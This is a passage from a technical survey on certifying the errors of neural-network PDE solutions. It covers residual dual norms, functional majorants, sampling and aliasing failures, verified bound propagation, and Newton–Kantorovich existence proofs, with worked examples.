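For a proposal v, the residual is the rule R that assigns to each test function the number R(w) = f(w) − b(v, w). Since f(w) = b(u, w), this number equals b(u − v, w). The dual norm ‖R‖\* is the supremum of R(w)/‖w‖, so continuity makes it at most M‖u − v‖ and the inf-sup condition makes it at least γ‖u − v‖. Therefore

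‖R‖\*/M ≤ ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖R‖\*/γ.

For a matrix and Euclidean norms, M is the largest singular value, γ is the smallest, and M/γ is the condition number. For the rod in the energy norm, M and γ both equal 1, so the two bounds coincide. Changing to the dual norm does not remove the ill-conditioning of a problem close to resonance, because γ is still tiny.

A poor choice of norm can create a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on the error, even in a harmless problem. When Bastidas Olivares and colleagues advance their heat equation by one time step Δt, the left-hand side becomes b(v, w) = ∫v w dx + Δt ∫v′w′ dx. With the energy norm ‖v′‖, they obtain γ = Δt and M = 1 + Δt for their benchmark on an interval of length π. For a step of 1/128, the upper bound is therefore 129 times the lower bound. If the norm were the square root of ∫v² dx + Δt ∫(v′)² dx, both constants would equal 1.

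### Three ways to make the bound computable

A computer cannot try every test function, but the Riesz representation theorem replaces the search with an equation. For the rod, the equation is ∫ψ′w′ dx = R(w) for every w, where ψ is zero at both ends, and its solution gives ‖R‖\* = ‖ψ′‖. This ψ is the error u − v, so computing the norm exactly is as hard as solving the original problem. An approximate ψ takes less computation, and the norm is rarely needed to many digits. But a computation that uses only some of the test functions can find too small a supremum and so understate the error.

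*A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) moves this auxiliary equation to simpler domains. It treats the proposal as a black box and uses two simple shapes, one inside the real domain and one containing it. The test functions confined to the inner shape are a subset of those allowed on the real domain, so the supremum over them is a lower bound on the dual norm. Every test function allowed on the real domain, extended by zero, is also a test function on the outer shape, so the supremum there is an upper bound.

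The outer shape also allows test functions that the real domain does not, and these can inflate the upper bound. For a disc inside a square, the bound was about 100 times the true error. The method therefore penalises any slope a test function has outside the real domain. The upper bound holds for any penalty strength and approaches the exact dual norm as the penalty grows.

In a test on a square with a notch of variable angle, the penalised estimate on a fine grid with 1,024 cells per side was between 0 and 49% above a reference value of the dual norm. On coarser grids it sometimes fell below the reference, by up to 20% with 128 cells per side and up to 7% with 256. The theorem guarantees an upper bound, but the computed estimate may not be one if the grid is too coarse. The constants can also make the bounds inaccurate. In a time-dependent problem on a map of Arkansas, even the bounds computed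 on a fine mesh of the state itself differed from the true error by a factor of about 70.

Computing both bounds took about 0.16 seconds for the notched square, after about 15 minutes of training, and about 4 seconds for Arkansas, after about two hours of training. The method requires a linear equation and a proposal that satisfies the boundary condition exactly. Ernst and colleagues leave approximate boundary values to future work, and the disc example shows why they cannot simply ignore a small mismatch.

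Functional error majorants avoid the supremum altogether. Sergey Repin and others developed them from the late 1990s, and in 2021 Muzalevsky and Repin used them to bound the errors of PINN solutions. Fanaskov, Rudikov and Oseledets (2024), in *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates*, build them into the training of neural networks. The idea is to introduce an auxiliary function y as a guess at the true slope u′. For the rod and any smooth y,

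‖u′ − v′‖ ≤ ‖v′ − y‖ + (1/π)‖f + y′‖.

The proof adds and subtracts y. For any test function w,

∫(u′ − v′)w′ dx = ∫(f + y′)w dx + ∫(y − v′)w′ dx.

The L² norm of w is at most 1/π times that of w′, so the right-hand side is at most the stated bound times ‖w′‖. Setting w = u − v and dividing by ‖w′‖ completes the proof.

If y = u′, the majorant equals the error. If y = v′, the first term vanishes and the second is the ordinary L² residual divided by π. For proposal B, this gives 2.22, ten times the true energy error of 0.222. Moving y 90% of the way from v′ to u′ lowers the bound to 0.42. Because a poor y loosens the bound but leaves it valid, an unreliable method can be used to choose y.

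Searching for the best y can take about as much work as solving the original equation. Fanaskov and colleagues therefore train one network to produce v and y together, with the majorant as its loss, or train a second network to predict y for existing proposals. In their tests with smooth, varying coefficients, training on the majorant was more robust than training on the residual. Majorant training did worse on an L-shaped domain, with an average energy error of 0.027 against 0.014 for residual training and large variation between runs. The relative gap between the majorant and the error also varied more there than for a convection–diffusion equation, with a spread of 0.60 compared with 0.18.

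A majorant is guaranteed to bound the error only if its constant is correct. For an equation with unit coefficients on the unit square, the formula that Fanaskov and colleagues print divides the squared term ‖f + div y‖² by 4π², where div y is the two-dimensional counterpart of y′. The divisor should be 2π². Suppose that f = 0 and v = sin(πx₁) sin(πx₂). The true solution is then zero, and the squared energy error of v is π²/2, or about 4.93. With y equal to the gradient of v, the printed formula can give a value as low as 2.47, which is below the error it should bound. The corrected divisor gives 4.93.

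The third approach rewrites the equation as a first-order system before training, so that the network supplies the heat flow σ as well as the temperature v. For the rod, the residual then has two parts, σ − v′ and σ′ + f, and the loss is the sum of their squared L² norms. These are the two terms of the majorant with σ in place of y. The L² norm is its own dual, so there is no supremum to compute. The loss lies between two multiples of the squared error, measured in a norm that includes the temperature, its slope, the heat flow and the derivative of the heat flow. Losses with this property are called variationally correct. Because σ must have a derivative in L², the heat flow cannot jump at the edges of an inclusion, so the wrong solution in the sixteen-inclusion problem no longer has a residual of zero.

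*Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* extends this approach to nonlinear equations. If a proposal lies within a distance D of the solution, then

‖residual‖ ≥ (c − KD/2) · ‖error‖,

where c is the lower stability bound for the equation linearised at the solution, and K limits how fast the linearisation changes. The bound is useful only if D is below 2c/K, so someone must already know that the proposal is close. The paper removes this requirement for heat conduction with an added term κu³, where κ is not negative, and gives an error bound computable from the problem's data and the proposal alone. For diffusion whose coefficient depends on the solution, one also needs a prior limit on the solution and its slope. For rubber-like bodies under large deformation, the constants are unknown.

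The guaranteed constants are conservative. In the cubic problem with κ = 1,000, the theory allows an error of about 29 times the square root of the loss, but the actual ratio was between 0.35 and 1.22 over 500 test cases. The paper measured these errors against a finite element solution, which approximates the true one by polynomials on a mesh. That solution's own loss is 69% of the networks' average loss, so even a network that reproduced it exactly would not have zero loss. Computing the loss and its gradient took 0.08 to 0.15 seconds in the paper's three test problems, compared with 5 to 38 seconds for a finite element solution.

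The method of Ernst and colleagues is the most natural choice for a finished proposal from an unknown solver, provided the equation is linear and the constants are moderate. A majorant is safer if the auxiliary equation is hard to solve accurately, because its bound remains valid even when y is imperfect. A first-order loss must be chosen before training, but the training objective is then itself a meaningful measure of the error.

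### Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations

In 2022, Chuwei Wang, Shanda Li, Di He and Liwei Wang showed that the usual squared loss can be the wrong choice for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which describe the lowest future cost of steering a system from each possible state. Each state variable adds a dimension, so these equations may have a hundred dimensions or more.

They studied the Lᵖ norms, (∫|r|ᵖ dx)^(1/p). The usual choice is p = 2. Larger values of p give more weight to the largest residuals, and as p grows, the norm approaches the maximum norm. For a wide class of these equations, they proved that a small residual ensures a small error only if p is large enough, and that the required p grows with the number of dimensions.

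A simpler equation, −Δu = f in n dimensions, shows the effect of dimension. Adding a smooth bump of height 1 and width ε to the true solution gives an approximation whose largest error is 1. The bump's second derivatives are proportional to 1/ε² and its volume is proportional to εⁿ, so the Lᵖ norm of the residual is proportional to ε^(n/p − 2). In ten dimensions with p = 2, this is ε³, so making the bump ten times narrower divides the L² residual by 1,000 while the largest error stays at 1. With p = 5 the residual no longer shrinks, and with a larger p it grows. On the one-dimensional rod, even the L² residual grows as the bump narrows, so experience with low-dimensional problems can give false confidence in the squared loss.

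The 2022 team proposed training the network to minimise the maximum norm of the residual. Their algorithm first moves the sample points towards places where the residual is large, then adjusts the network to reduce the residual there. This resembles adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to make it fail. The algorithm may still miss the point where the residual is largest.

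Most later work still uses squared losses but squares different quantities. The majorant loss of 2024 and the first-order loss of 2026 are both built from integrals of squares, and both control an error in a stated norm. However, neither paper derives its bounds for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, and the 2025 certification method covers only linear equations. The 2022 objection therefore still applies to the plain squared loss on Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations.

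### When only one output matters

An engineer may need only one number from a solution, such as the average temperature of the rod. A bound on the whole error is then stricter than necessary. Goal-oriented bounds, which Roland Becker and Rolf Rannacher developed into a widely used method in the 1990s, estimate the error in that number directly.

Let J(u) be an output that depends linearly on the solution. The method solves one further problem, called the adjoint problem, which is to find z such that b(w, z) = J(w) for every w. Setting w = u − v gives

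J(u) − J(v) = b(u − v, z) = R(z).

The error in the output is the integral of the residual weighted by the adjoint solution z. For the average temperature of the rod, z solves −z″ = 1 with z = 0 at both ends, which gives z = x(1 − x)/2. A residual in the middle of the rod therefore affects the average more than a residual of the same size near the ends.

Take f = π² sin(πx), for which the true solution is sin(πx), with an average of 2/π, or 0.6366. The proposal v = 4x(1 − x) has an average of 0.6667. Its weighted residual is

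∫ (π² sin(πx) − 8) · x(1 − x)/2 dx = 2/π − 2/3 = −0.0300,

which is exactly the error in the average. This calculation does not use the true solution.

In most problems, only an approximation z̃ to z is available. The remaining error is R(z − z̃), which is at most the dual norm of the residual times the energy norm of z − z̃. Suppose z̃ joins eleven evenly spaced values of z by straight lines. The weighted residual becomes −0.0286, which corrects the average from 0.6667 to 0.6380. The dual norm of the residual is 0.287 and the energy norm of z − z̃ is 0.0289, so the corrected average is guaranteed to be within 0.0083 of the true value. The actual difference is 0.0014. Many programs report only the weighted residual, which gives an estimate of the error instead of a guaranteed bound. If the equation or the output is nonlinear, linearising it adds another term that also needs a bound.

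A goal-oriented bound can be useful even when the stability constant for the whole solution is very large, as it was for the string close to resonance, where it was 100 million. Suppose the output is the height of the component sin(2πx). Its adjoint solution is 2 sin(2πx)/(3π² + δ), where δ = 10⁻⁸, so the error in this output is at most about 0.05 times the L² residual. The proposal whose overall error was 100% gives this output exactly right. For the height of the component sin(πx), the corresponding factor is about 141 million, so the residual gives almost no useful information about the error in that output.

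## Residuals checked at only some points

Most of the bounds so far use the size of the residual over the whole domain, but a PINN's loss measures the residual only at sampled points. Inferring a small error from a small loss therefore takes two steps. The sampling step is the inference from a small residual at those points to a small residual everywhere, and the stability step is the inference from a small residual everywhere to a small error. Either step can fail even if the other holds.

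Wang and colleagues give an example in which only the sampling step fails. The equation is −u″ = π² sin(πx) with both ends at zero, and its solution is sin(πx). Place m − 1 sample points at 1/m, 2/m, …, (m − 1)/m. The proposal sin(πx) + sin(mπx) has the residual

m²π² sin(mπx),

which is zero at every sample point and at both ends. The added ripple is as large as the solution, so the relative error in the L² norm is 100%.

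With m = 50 there are 49 sample points and the loss is zero, but halfway between neighbouring points the size of the residual is about 24,700. The stability step still gives a correct bound on the error, one eighth of the largest residual, but that is about 3,080 and so very pessimistic for a largest error of about 1. Evaluating the residual at one more point, x = 0.01, would have exposed the fault. Extra points would not have helped with the string close to resonance, because its residual was tiny everywhere.

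Mukherjee and colleagues simplify the example to the equation f(x) = 0, for which the residual equals the proposal and the stability constant is 1. Their proposal is zero at n + 1 evenly spaced points and rises to 1 between them with slope 2ⁿ. For n = 10, it equals 1 on 98% of the interval.

### Why training makes this worse

If someone chose a proposal without knowing the sample points, a zero residual at all 49 of them would be strong evidence that the residual is small almost everywhere. But training adjusts the proposal until the residual is small at exactly those points, and the loss doesn't depend on the residual between them, so small residuals at the sample points no longer provide this evidence.

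The proposal v = sin(101πx)/10,201 also has zero loss on the same 49 points, just like the true solution. The proposal's residual is π² sin(101πx) − π² sin(πx), and the two sines are equal at x = j/50 because 101πj/50 exceeds πj/50 by j full turns. Signal engineers call this aliasing. The proposal never exceeds 0.0001 in size, so it is nearly zero everywhere and its error is about 100%.

A preference for small weights can even favour the wrong answer. In an extreme learning machine, the inner weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the output weights. Suppose such a network had two hidden units, sin(πx) and sin(101πx). The true solution has output weights of 1 and 0, while the false one has 0 and 0.0001, so a penalty on the squared output weights would select the false one.

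In 2023, Nathan Doumèche, Gérard Biau and Claire Boyer proved that ordinary PINN training can overfit in this way. They constructed networks whose loss at the sample points tends to zero while the mean squared residual over the domain grows without limit. To prevent this, they penalized the squares of all the network's parameters, weakening the penalty slowly as the number of points rises. The penalty includes the inner weights, which a tanh network needs to make fast ripples, so it restores the link between the residual at the sample points and the residual over the domain. For linear equations, they added a penalty on the proposal's derivatives so that the networks also converge to a solution.

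Training does not always find such functions. Howard and colleagues trained their 97-parameter network on 50 points, and its residual was at most 0.077 everywhere. But the residual can be large in places even when its average over a dense sample is low. In a test by Mukherjee and colleagues on the Van der Pol equation, which describes a nonlinear oscillator, the mean squared residual was of the order of 10⁻⁶, so a typical residual was about 0.001. The largest residual among 70,000 test points was as high as 0.12.

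### What fresh random points can establish

Residuals at random points drawn after training give some evidence about the rest of the domain, because the network was not trained on those points. If the residual exceeds 0.01 on a fraction p of the domain, the chance that N fresh points all miss that part is (1 − p)^N. So if 3,000 fresh points all give residuals below 0.01, we can be 95% confident that the residual is below 0.01 on at least 99.9% of the domain.

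A large residual on the remaining 0.1% can mean a large error. In the earlier example of the rod with f = 0 and the tent-shaped proposal that peaks at 0.5, a smooth network can round off the kink over a stretch of length 0.0001. The residual is then about 20,000 on that stretch and zero everywhere else, and the error is still about 0.5. A sample of 3,000 random points misses the stretch 74% of the time, and even 30,000 points miss it 5% of the time.

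Estimating the mean squared residual runs into the same difficulty. If the squared residual always lies between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over n random points is wrong by more than t to

2 exp(−2nt²/M²).

For the rounded tent, M is 400 million. With 30,000 points and 95% confidence, the inequality guarantees only that the sample average is within about 3 million of the true mean square, which is 40,000. M must also bound the residual over the whole domain, and a sample cannot provide that bound.

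Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the network does not depend on the points, but a trained network depends on its training points. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a result that allows for this dependence if all the networks lie in a compact set. For any tolerance, a finite number K of representative networks then approximates the whole set. The chance that the sample gives a misleading estimate for at least one representative is at most K times the chance for a single one, so the number of points needed grows with the logarithm of K. At 95% confidence, a million representatives require about 4.7 times as many points as one network, and e^10,000 representatives require about 2,700 times as many. The theorem guarantees success as the number of points tends to infinity, but it does not give the size of K. People also need more held-out points if they use them repeatedly to choose between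 networks.

### Limits on steepness

Suppose that the residual's slope never exceeds L and that every point of the domain lies within a distance δ of a sample point. Then

largest residual anywhere ≤ largest sampled residual + Lδ.

This bound holds in Wang's example even though the residual is zero at the sample points. For m = 50, the slope of the residual reaches about 3.9 million. If we count the two ends as sample points, δ is 0.01, so the bound is about 38,800, compared with a true maximum of 24,700.

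A derivative bound plays the same role in *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022), which presents an early method for computing rigorous error bounds for PINNs without the true solution. For equations that evolve in time, the error bound contains an integral of the residual's size over time. Hillebrecht and Unger compute this integral with the trapezoidal rule, using n equal steps, and add a term proportional to K/n², where K bounds the second derivative of the integrand. Without a valid K, the result would be only an estimate.

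Such bounds can require very many points. If L = 100 and the added term Lδ must not exceed 0.01, a one-dimensional problem needs 5,000 points, a two-dimensional problem needs 25 million and a five-dimensional problem needs about 3 × 10¹⁸. L is also hard to find. For a second-order equation it involves the network's third derivative, and the usual estimates multiply the sizes of the weights in successive layers, which tends to give values that are far too large. In the three-dimensional heat test of Mukherjee and colleagues, even the lowest estimate of a network's own maximum slope was 198, while the true solution's slope never exceeds about 3.1.

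Theorem 1 in the same paper covers training with the paper's steepness penalty. The loss is

largest sampled residual + max(0, L(v) − L_max) + |v(x₀) − y₀|,

where L(v) is a computable upper estimate of the proposal's slope, L_max is a chosen limit, and y₀ is the required value at one point x₀. The theorem states that if this loss tends to zero while the sample points fill the domain, the networks converge to the solution. The proof goes as follows:

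1. The last two terms keep all the networks in a compact set.
2. On a compact set, there is a distance δ, the same for every network, over which the residual changes by less than ε/2.
3. Once the sample points are dense enough, every point of the domain has one within δ.
4. The residual is therefore less than ε/2 plus the loss everywhere, and the loss eventually falls below ε/2.

If L_max is smaller than the true solution's slope, the loss cannot tend to zero, so the theorem does not apply and gives no false guarantee.

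A more serious restriction is the assumption that a uniformly small change in v changes the residual only slightly. This assumption fails for differential equations, as the aliasing example shows. The false solutions sin((2m + 1)πx)/(2m + 1)² have zero residual at all the sample points and the right values at both ends. Their slope is at most π/(2m + 1), which is below the true solution's maximum slope of π. They would therefore pass the test in Theorem 1 for every m, but as m grows they converge to zero instead of to the true solution. A limit on the slope of v″ would exclude them, because that slope reaches (2m + 1)π³.

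### Restricting the class of networks

Even when the sampled residual is zero, the slope bound leaves the term Lδ. A limit on how fast the residual varies relative to its own size removes that term. Divide the rod into cells of width h with one sample point in each, and let s be the step function that equals the sampled residual throughout each cell. In the L² norm,

‖r‖ ≤ ‖s‖ + h‖r′‖.

Suppose that ‖r′‖ ≤ K‖r‖, a condition called an inverse inequality. If hK is at most 1/2, the last term is at most half of ‖r‖, and moving it to the left gives ‖r‖ ≤ 2‖s‖. So if the sampled residual is zero, the residual is zero everywhere. For Wang's ripple with m = 50, K is 50π, or about 157, so the argument needs at least 315 cells and does not apply with only 50.

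Ling, Ma and Sun (2026), in *Stable Admissible Neural Classes and Convergent Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, carry this idea from older kernel methods to neural networks. They treat linear elliptic equations, which include steady heat conduction, in up to three dimensions with given boundary values. They assign each network a length scale h_θ and admit it only if its interior and boundary residuals satisfy inverse inequalities at that scale. If the sample points are dense enough compared with h_θ, the squared error of every admitted network, in a norm that includes second derivatives, is at most a constant times

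h_X^d · Σ(interior residual)² + h_Y^(d−4) · Σ(boundary mismatch)².

Here d is the dimension, h_X measures the gaps between interior points, and h_Y measures the gaps between boundary points. Compared with an ordinary boundary integral, the second sum has an extra factor of 1/h_Y³, which is a million for gaps of 0.01. The boundary weight therefore grows as the boundary points become denser. On the disc, no fixed boundary weight was enough to control the energy.

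Ling and colleagues also construct tanh networks in the restricted class that approach the true solution, so minimising the loss over that class converges. They prove convergence for ordinary, unrestricted training only under further conditions.

The inverse inequalities involve the residual over the whole domain, so they can't be checked exactly from samples. In computations, the team replaces them with penalties estimated from data. A penalty that compared r′ with r at the sample points would catch sin(mπx), which is steepest where it is zero, but would miss 1 − cos(2mπx), which is zero and flat at all of those points. The theorem also doesn't give a numerical value for the constant in the error bound, so it shows when sampling is safe but does not by itself certify a particular network.

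### Verified bounds over whole regions

Verification software avoids sampling by computing with whole regions at once. Interval arithmetic, for example, can bound x(1 − x) for all x between 0 and 1. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so the product is at most 1. The true maximum is 0.25, and the bound is loose because the calculation ignores that 1 − x is small when x is large. Splitting the interval into 10 cells lowers the bound to 0.30, and 100 cells lower it to 0.255. The bound is valid for any number of cells.

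For a neural network, the same calculation runs through each layer and each derivative in the equation. Bound-propagation methods such as CROWN bound each quantity by two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers, which preserves some of the cancellation that intervals lose. Other tools, such as dReal, search the domain for a point where the residual exceeds a stated limit and try to prove that none exists.

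*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* extends bound propagation to neural operators, networks that take a whole function, such as a heat source, and return the corresponding solution. Samples of the input can mislead too. In one example, the inputs sin(2πx) and sin(2πx) + 0.1(1 − cos(16πx)) agree at eight evenly spaced grid points, but a simple operator gives outputs that differ by 0.1 everywhere. The paper's method replaces sums over grid points with integrals and bounds the integration error. It then bounds the output's values at the nodes and its slope within each cell. This repeats the steepness argument with a separate slope bound for each of up to 268 million cells, so a steep region does not loosen the bound elsewhere.

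### How tight the verified bounds are

Mukherjee and colleagues divided each two-dimensional domain into 10,000 cells and verified the residuals with the bound-propagation tool autoLiRPA. They then applied a stability bound for each equation. The nonlinear Allen–Cahn equation describes how two phases of a material separate.

| Equation | Verified residual | Certified error | Reference error | Ratio of errors | Time for residual |
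|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 2 dimensions | 0.032 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2.2 | 45 min |
| Heat, 1 dimension | 0.0032 | 0.0035 | 0.0027 | 1.3 | 34 min |
| Wave, 1 dimension | 0.000072 | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 1.9 | 34 min |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.9 | 45 min |

The paper's table appears to swap the headings for the Allen–Cahn residual and the initial mismatch. This report switches them back because only that order reproduces the certified error: e × 0.00066 + (e − 1) × 0.0228 = 0.041.

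For the three linear equations, the reference error is itself an upper bound from the same software, so the actual errors may be much smaller than ratios this close to 1 suggest. For the three-dimensional heat equation, an extreme learning machine of the same width had a largest error of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at 6,000 test points. That was a different problem, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that 1.3 greatly understates how loose the heat bound is. The Allen–Cahn ratio is more informative because its reference is an independent numerical solution.

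The team also reports a certified error of 0.0155 for an elasticity problem, against a reference of 0.0106. The certificate has a gap because its proof assumes that the largest mismatch on the boundary controls the H^(1/2) norm, and the disc example shows that it does not. The boundary contributes about 0.013 of the bound.

For the Van der Pol equation over one unit of time, the certified errors were between 34 and 363 times the reference errors. The basic stability constant for such equations grows like e^(LT), where L is an upper bound on how fast the right-hand side changes with the state and T is the duration. With L = 5 and T = 2, e^(LT) is about 22,000. The team kept the bounds usable by dividing the time span into short intervals and recalculating the constants for each.

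*Function-Space Certification* gives results for four small neural operators on an Nvidia B300 processor. The Burgers equation describes a simple viscous flow, and the Helmholtz equation describes vibration at a fixed frequency, here close to resonance. The Burgers figures are L² norms and the others are maximum norms.

| Equation | Verified residual | Certified error | Reference error | Ratio of errors | Time |
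|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1 dimension | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.0031 | 5 | 29 s |
| Poisson, 2 dimensions | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.0049 | 76 | 9 min |
| Burgers | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.0024 | 430 | 6 min |
| Helmholtz | 0.28 | 18 | 0.00070 | 26,000 | 38 s |

Almost none of this looseness comes from the sampling step. The method also computes a lower bound on the size of each residual, and the two bounds differed by at most 1.3% of the upper one. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* attributes the large ratios to the worst-case assumptions in the stability estimates. In the Helmholtz case, the estimate allows an error about 64 times the residual, but the actual error was about 1/400 of it, so the residual must have contained very little of the resonant component. For the two-dimensional Poisson equation, the constant is only 1/8, and the looseness more likely comes from the maximum norm,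 which exaggerates rapid oscillations. Using more cells would not tighten either error bound much, but a better-matched norm might.

A verified residual can be useful even if no practical error bound exists. The same paper follows a neural operator through 25 steps of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos for which worst-case stability constants grow exponentially with time. The verified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to around 100,000 by step 11 as the predicted field developed sharp features. The verified upper and lower bounds stayed within 15% of each other throughout, so the jump was a real failure of the network, not an artefact of the verification. These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, because the method does not yet account for rounding in the network's own calculations.

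## From a small residual to a proof that a solution exists nearby

The equation x² + 0.000001 = 0 has no real solution, but the proposal x = 0 leaves a residual of only 0.000001. The same proposal leaves a residual of the same size for x² − 0.000001 = 0, which has two solutions, 0.001 and −0.001. So we can't determine whether a solution exists from the size of the residual alone. A linear system with an invertible matrix always has exactly one solution, but for a nonlinear equation, existence often needs its own proof, and a good numerical approximation can be the main ingredient.

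### The Newton–Kantorovich theorem

Newton's method improves a proposal z for the equation F(x) = 0 by replacing F with its best linear approximation near z. With one unknown, the new proposal is z − F(z)/F′(z), where F′(z) is the slope of F at z. In 1948 Leonid Kantorovich showed how to turn this step into a proof of existence. His theorem uses three numbers:

- **The residual.** r is the size of F(z).
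- **The inverse of the derivative.** B is the norm of F′(z)⁻¹. With one unknown, this is 1 divided by the size of the slope. With several unknowns F′(z) is a matrix, and if the unknown is a function it is a linear operator.
- **The variation of the derivative.** L is a number such that ‖F′(x) − F′(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y near z.

If 2B²Lr ≤ 1, then F(x) = 0 has a solution within the distance

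ρ = (1 − √(1 − 2B²Lr)) / (BL)

of z, provided that L is valid throughout that distance. The value of ρ always lies between Br and 2Br. For a linear equation the derivative is constant, so L can be as close to zero as we like, and ρ approaches Br, the familiar bound ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖.

For x² − 2 = 0 and the proposal 1.414, the residual has size r = 0.000604 and the slope is 2.828, so B = 1/2.828, or about 0.3536. The slope 2x changes at the constant rate L = 2. Then 2B²Lr is about 0.0003, far below 1, and ρ is about 0.0002136. The theorem guarantees a root within that distance, and √2 is 0.0002136 away. It also guarantees no other root within 2.8277 of the proposal, and the other root, −√2, is 2.8282 away.

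| Equation | Proposal | Size of residual | 2B²Lr | Guaranteed distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 2 = 0 | 1.414 | 0.000604 | 0.0003 | 0.0002136 | 0.0002136 |
| x² − 2 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.414 |
| x² − 2 = 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 7 | None | 0.914 |
| x² + 0.000001 = 0 | 0.1 | 0.010001 | 1.0001 | None | No solution |
| x² + 0.000001 = 0 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 2 | None | No solution |

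The proposal 0.5 fails the test although a root exists, so failing the test does not prove that no root exists. The equation x² + 0.000001 = 0 has no real root, and no real proposal z passes the test, however small its residual. The number 2B²Lr equals (z² + 0.000001)/z², which exceeds 1 for every nonzero z. At z = 0, where the residual is smallest, the slope is zero, so B does not exist and the test cannot be applied.

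The proof of the theorem is short, except in the borderline case 2B²Lr = 1. Let T(x) = x − F′(z)⁻¹F(x). Any fixed point of T solves F(x) = 0.

1. T moves z by at most Br.
2. At distance s from z, the derivative of T is F′(z)⁻¹(F′(z) − F′(x)), whose size is at most BLs.
3. T therefore sends any point within ρ of z to a point within Br + BLρ²/2 of z.
4. If Br + BLρ²/2 ≤ ρ, then T maps the ball of radius ρ around z into itself. Some ρ satisfies this inequality exactly when 2B²Lr ≤ 1, and the smallest is the ρ given above.
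5. For that ρ, BLρ is below 1, so T brings any two points of the ball closer together by at least that factor. Applying T again and again gives a sequence that converges to a fixed point.

The argument for Shapley's stochastic games used a map that brings points closer together everywhere. Here T only has to do so in a region around the proposal, but the residual must be small enough that T maps that region into itself.

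### Making the check rigorous

A computer rounds the numbers it calculates, so a proof that uses them must account for the rounding errors. Interval arithmetic does this by storing a lower and an upper bound for each number. After every operation, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between them.

Four significant digits are enough to prove that √2 exists near 1.414. The exact square of 1.414 is 1.999396, which lies between 1.999 and 2.000, so the residual has size at most 0.001. The inverse of the slope is at most 0.3537. With these bounds, 2B²Lr is at most about 0.0005, which proves that a root lies within 0.00036 of 1.414. Less precise arithmetic gives a larger radius, but the proof is still valid.

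The machine doesn't need the exact inverse of the derivative either. Any approximate inverse A will do if it is itself invertible and some ρ satisfies

‖A F(z)‖ + ‖I − A F′(z)‖ρ + ‖A‖Lρ²/2 ≤ ρ,

where I is the identity. For √2, the rough value A = 0.35 gives 0.0002114 + 0.0102ρ + 0.35ρ² ≤ ρ, which holds for ρ = 0.000214. This matters when the unknown is a function, because nobody can write down the exact inverse of most operators. Ordinary software can compute A without any guarantee, since an inaccurate A makes the inequality fail instead of making it falsely hold.

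Ramon Moore's interval version of Newton's method starts from a range that may contain a root, such as 1.4 to 1.5 for F(x) = x² − 2. By the mean value theorem, any root in the range equals z − F(z)/F′(c) for some c in the range, where z can be the midpoint, 1.45. Here F(z) is 0.1025 and the slope lies between 2.8 and 3.0, so any root must lie between 1.4133 and 1.4159. This new range is inside the original one, which proves that there is exactly one root between 1.4 and 1.5. Starting from 1.5 to 1.6, the same calculation gives 1.4158 to 1.4243, which is entirely outside the starting range, so there is no root between 1.5 and 1.6.

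### A rod that heats itself

The theorem works in the same way when the unknown is a function. Suppose that a rod releases more heat as it warms, as some chemically reacting materials do. Its steady temperature satisfies

−u″ = q eᵘ, with u(0) = u(1) = 0,

where q measures the strength of the reaction. A steady temperature exists only if q is at most about 3.51. Above that limit, the rod produces heat faster than its ends can remove it.

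Let q = 1 and take the crude proposal u = 0. Its residual has size 1 at every point. To apply the theorem, let G(f) be the steady temperature that an ordinary heat source f produces. The maximum of |G(f)| is at most 1/8 of the maximum of |f|. The equation becomes u − G(eᵘ) = 0, and the theorem's three ingredients in the maximum norm are as follows.

- At u = 0, the left-hand side is −G(1) = −x(1 − x)/2, so r = 0.125.
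- The derivative at u = 0 sends a function w to w − G(w). Since G shrinks functions by at least a factor of 8, the inverse has norm at most 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7.
- As long as the temperature stays within 0.2 of zero, the derivative varies at a rate of at most e^0.2/8, or about 0.153.

These give 2B²Lr ≈ 0.05 and ρ ≈ 0.145, so there is a steady temperature that is at most 0.145 everywhere. This solution peaks at 0.1405. The equation has a second solution, which peaks at about 4.09. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because it lies far outside the region where the estimates hold.

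If q exceeds its limit by one millionth, the equation has no solution, even though the solution for the limiting value of q leaves a residual of at most 0.0000033 in it. At the limit the derivative has no inverse, just as the slope of x² + 0.000001 is zero at x = 0. A residual of a few millionths may therefore fail to prove that a solution exists, although a residual of 1 can be enough in other cases.

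### Turning a blow-up into a steady state

The Euler equations describe the flow of a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity. A singularity, or blow-up, forms if some quantity in an initially smooth flow becomes infinite in a finite time. For the Euler equations this quantity is usually the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. A simulation alone cannot prove that a singularity forms, because it must stop while its numbers are still finite.

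A change of variables makes the question easier to handle. The equation y′ = y² has the solution y = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. Let Y = (T − t)y and measure time by s = −log(T − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches T. The equation becomes

dY/ds = Y² − Y,

and the blow-up becomes the steady state Y = 1. To prove that y becomes infinite, it's enough to show that Y stays above 0.9, say, for all s, because y is then at least 0.9/(T − t).

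For a fluid, the change of variables also zooms in on the point where the singularity forms. A flow that keeps the same shape as it shrinks is self-similar, and its steady state in the new variables is a function called the profile. A computer can look for an approximate profile and calculate its residual in the steady equations.

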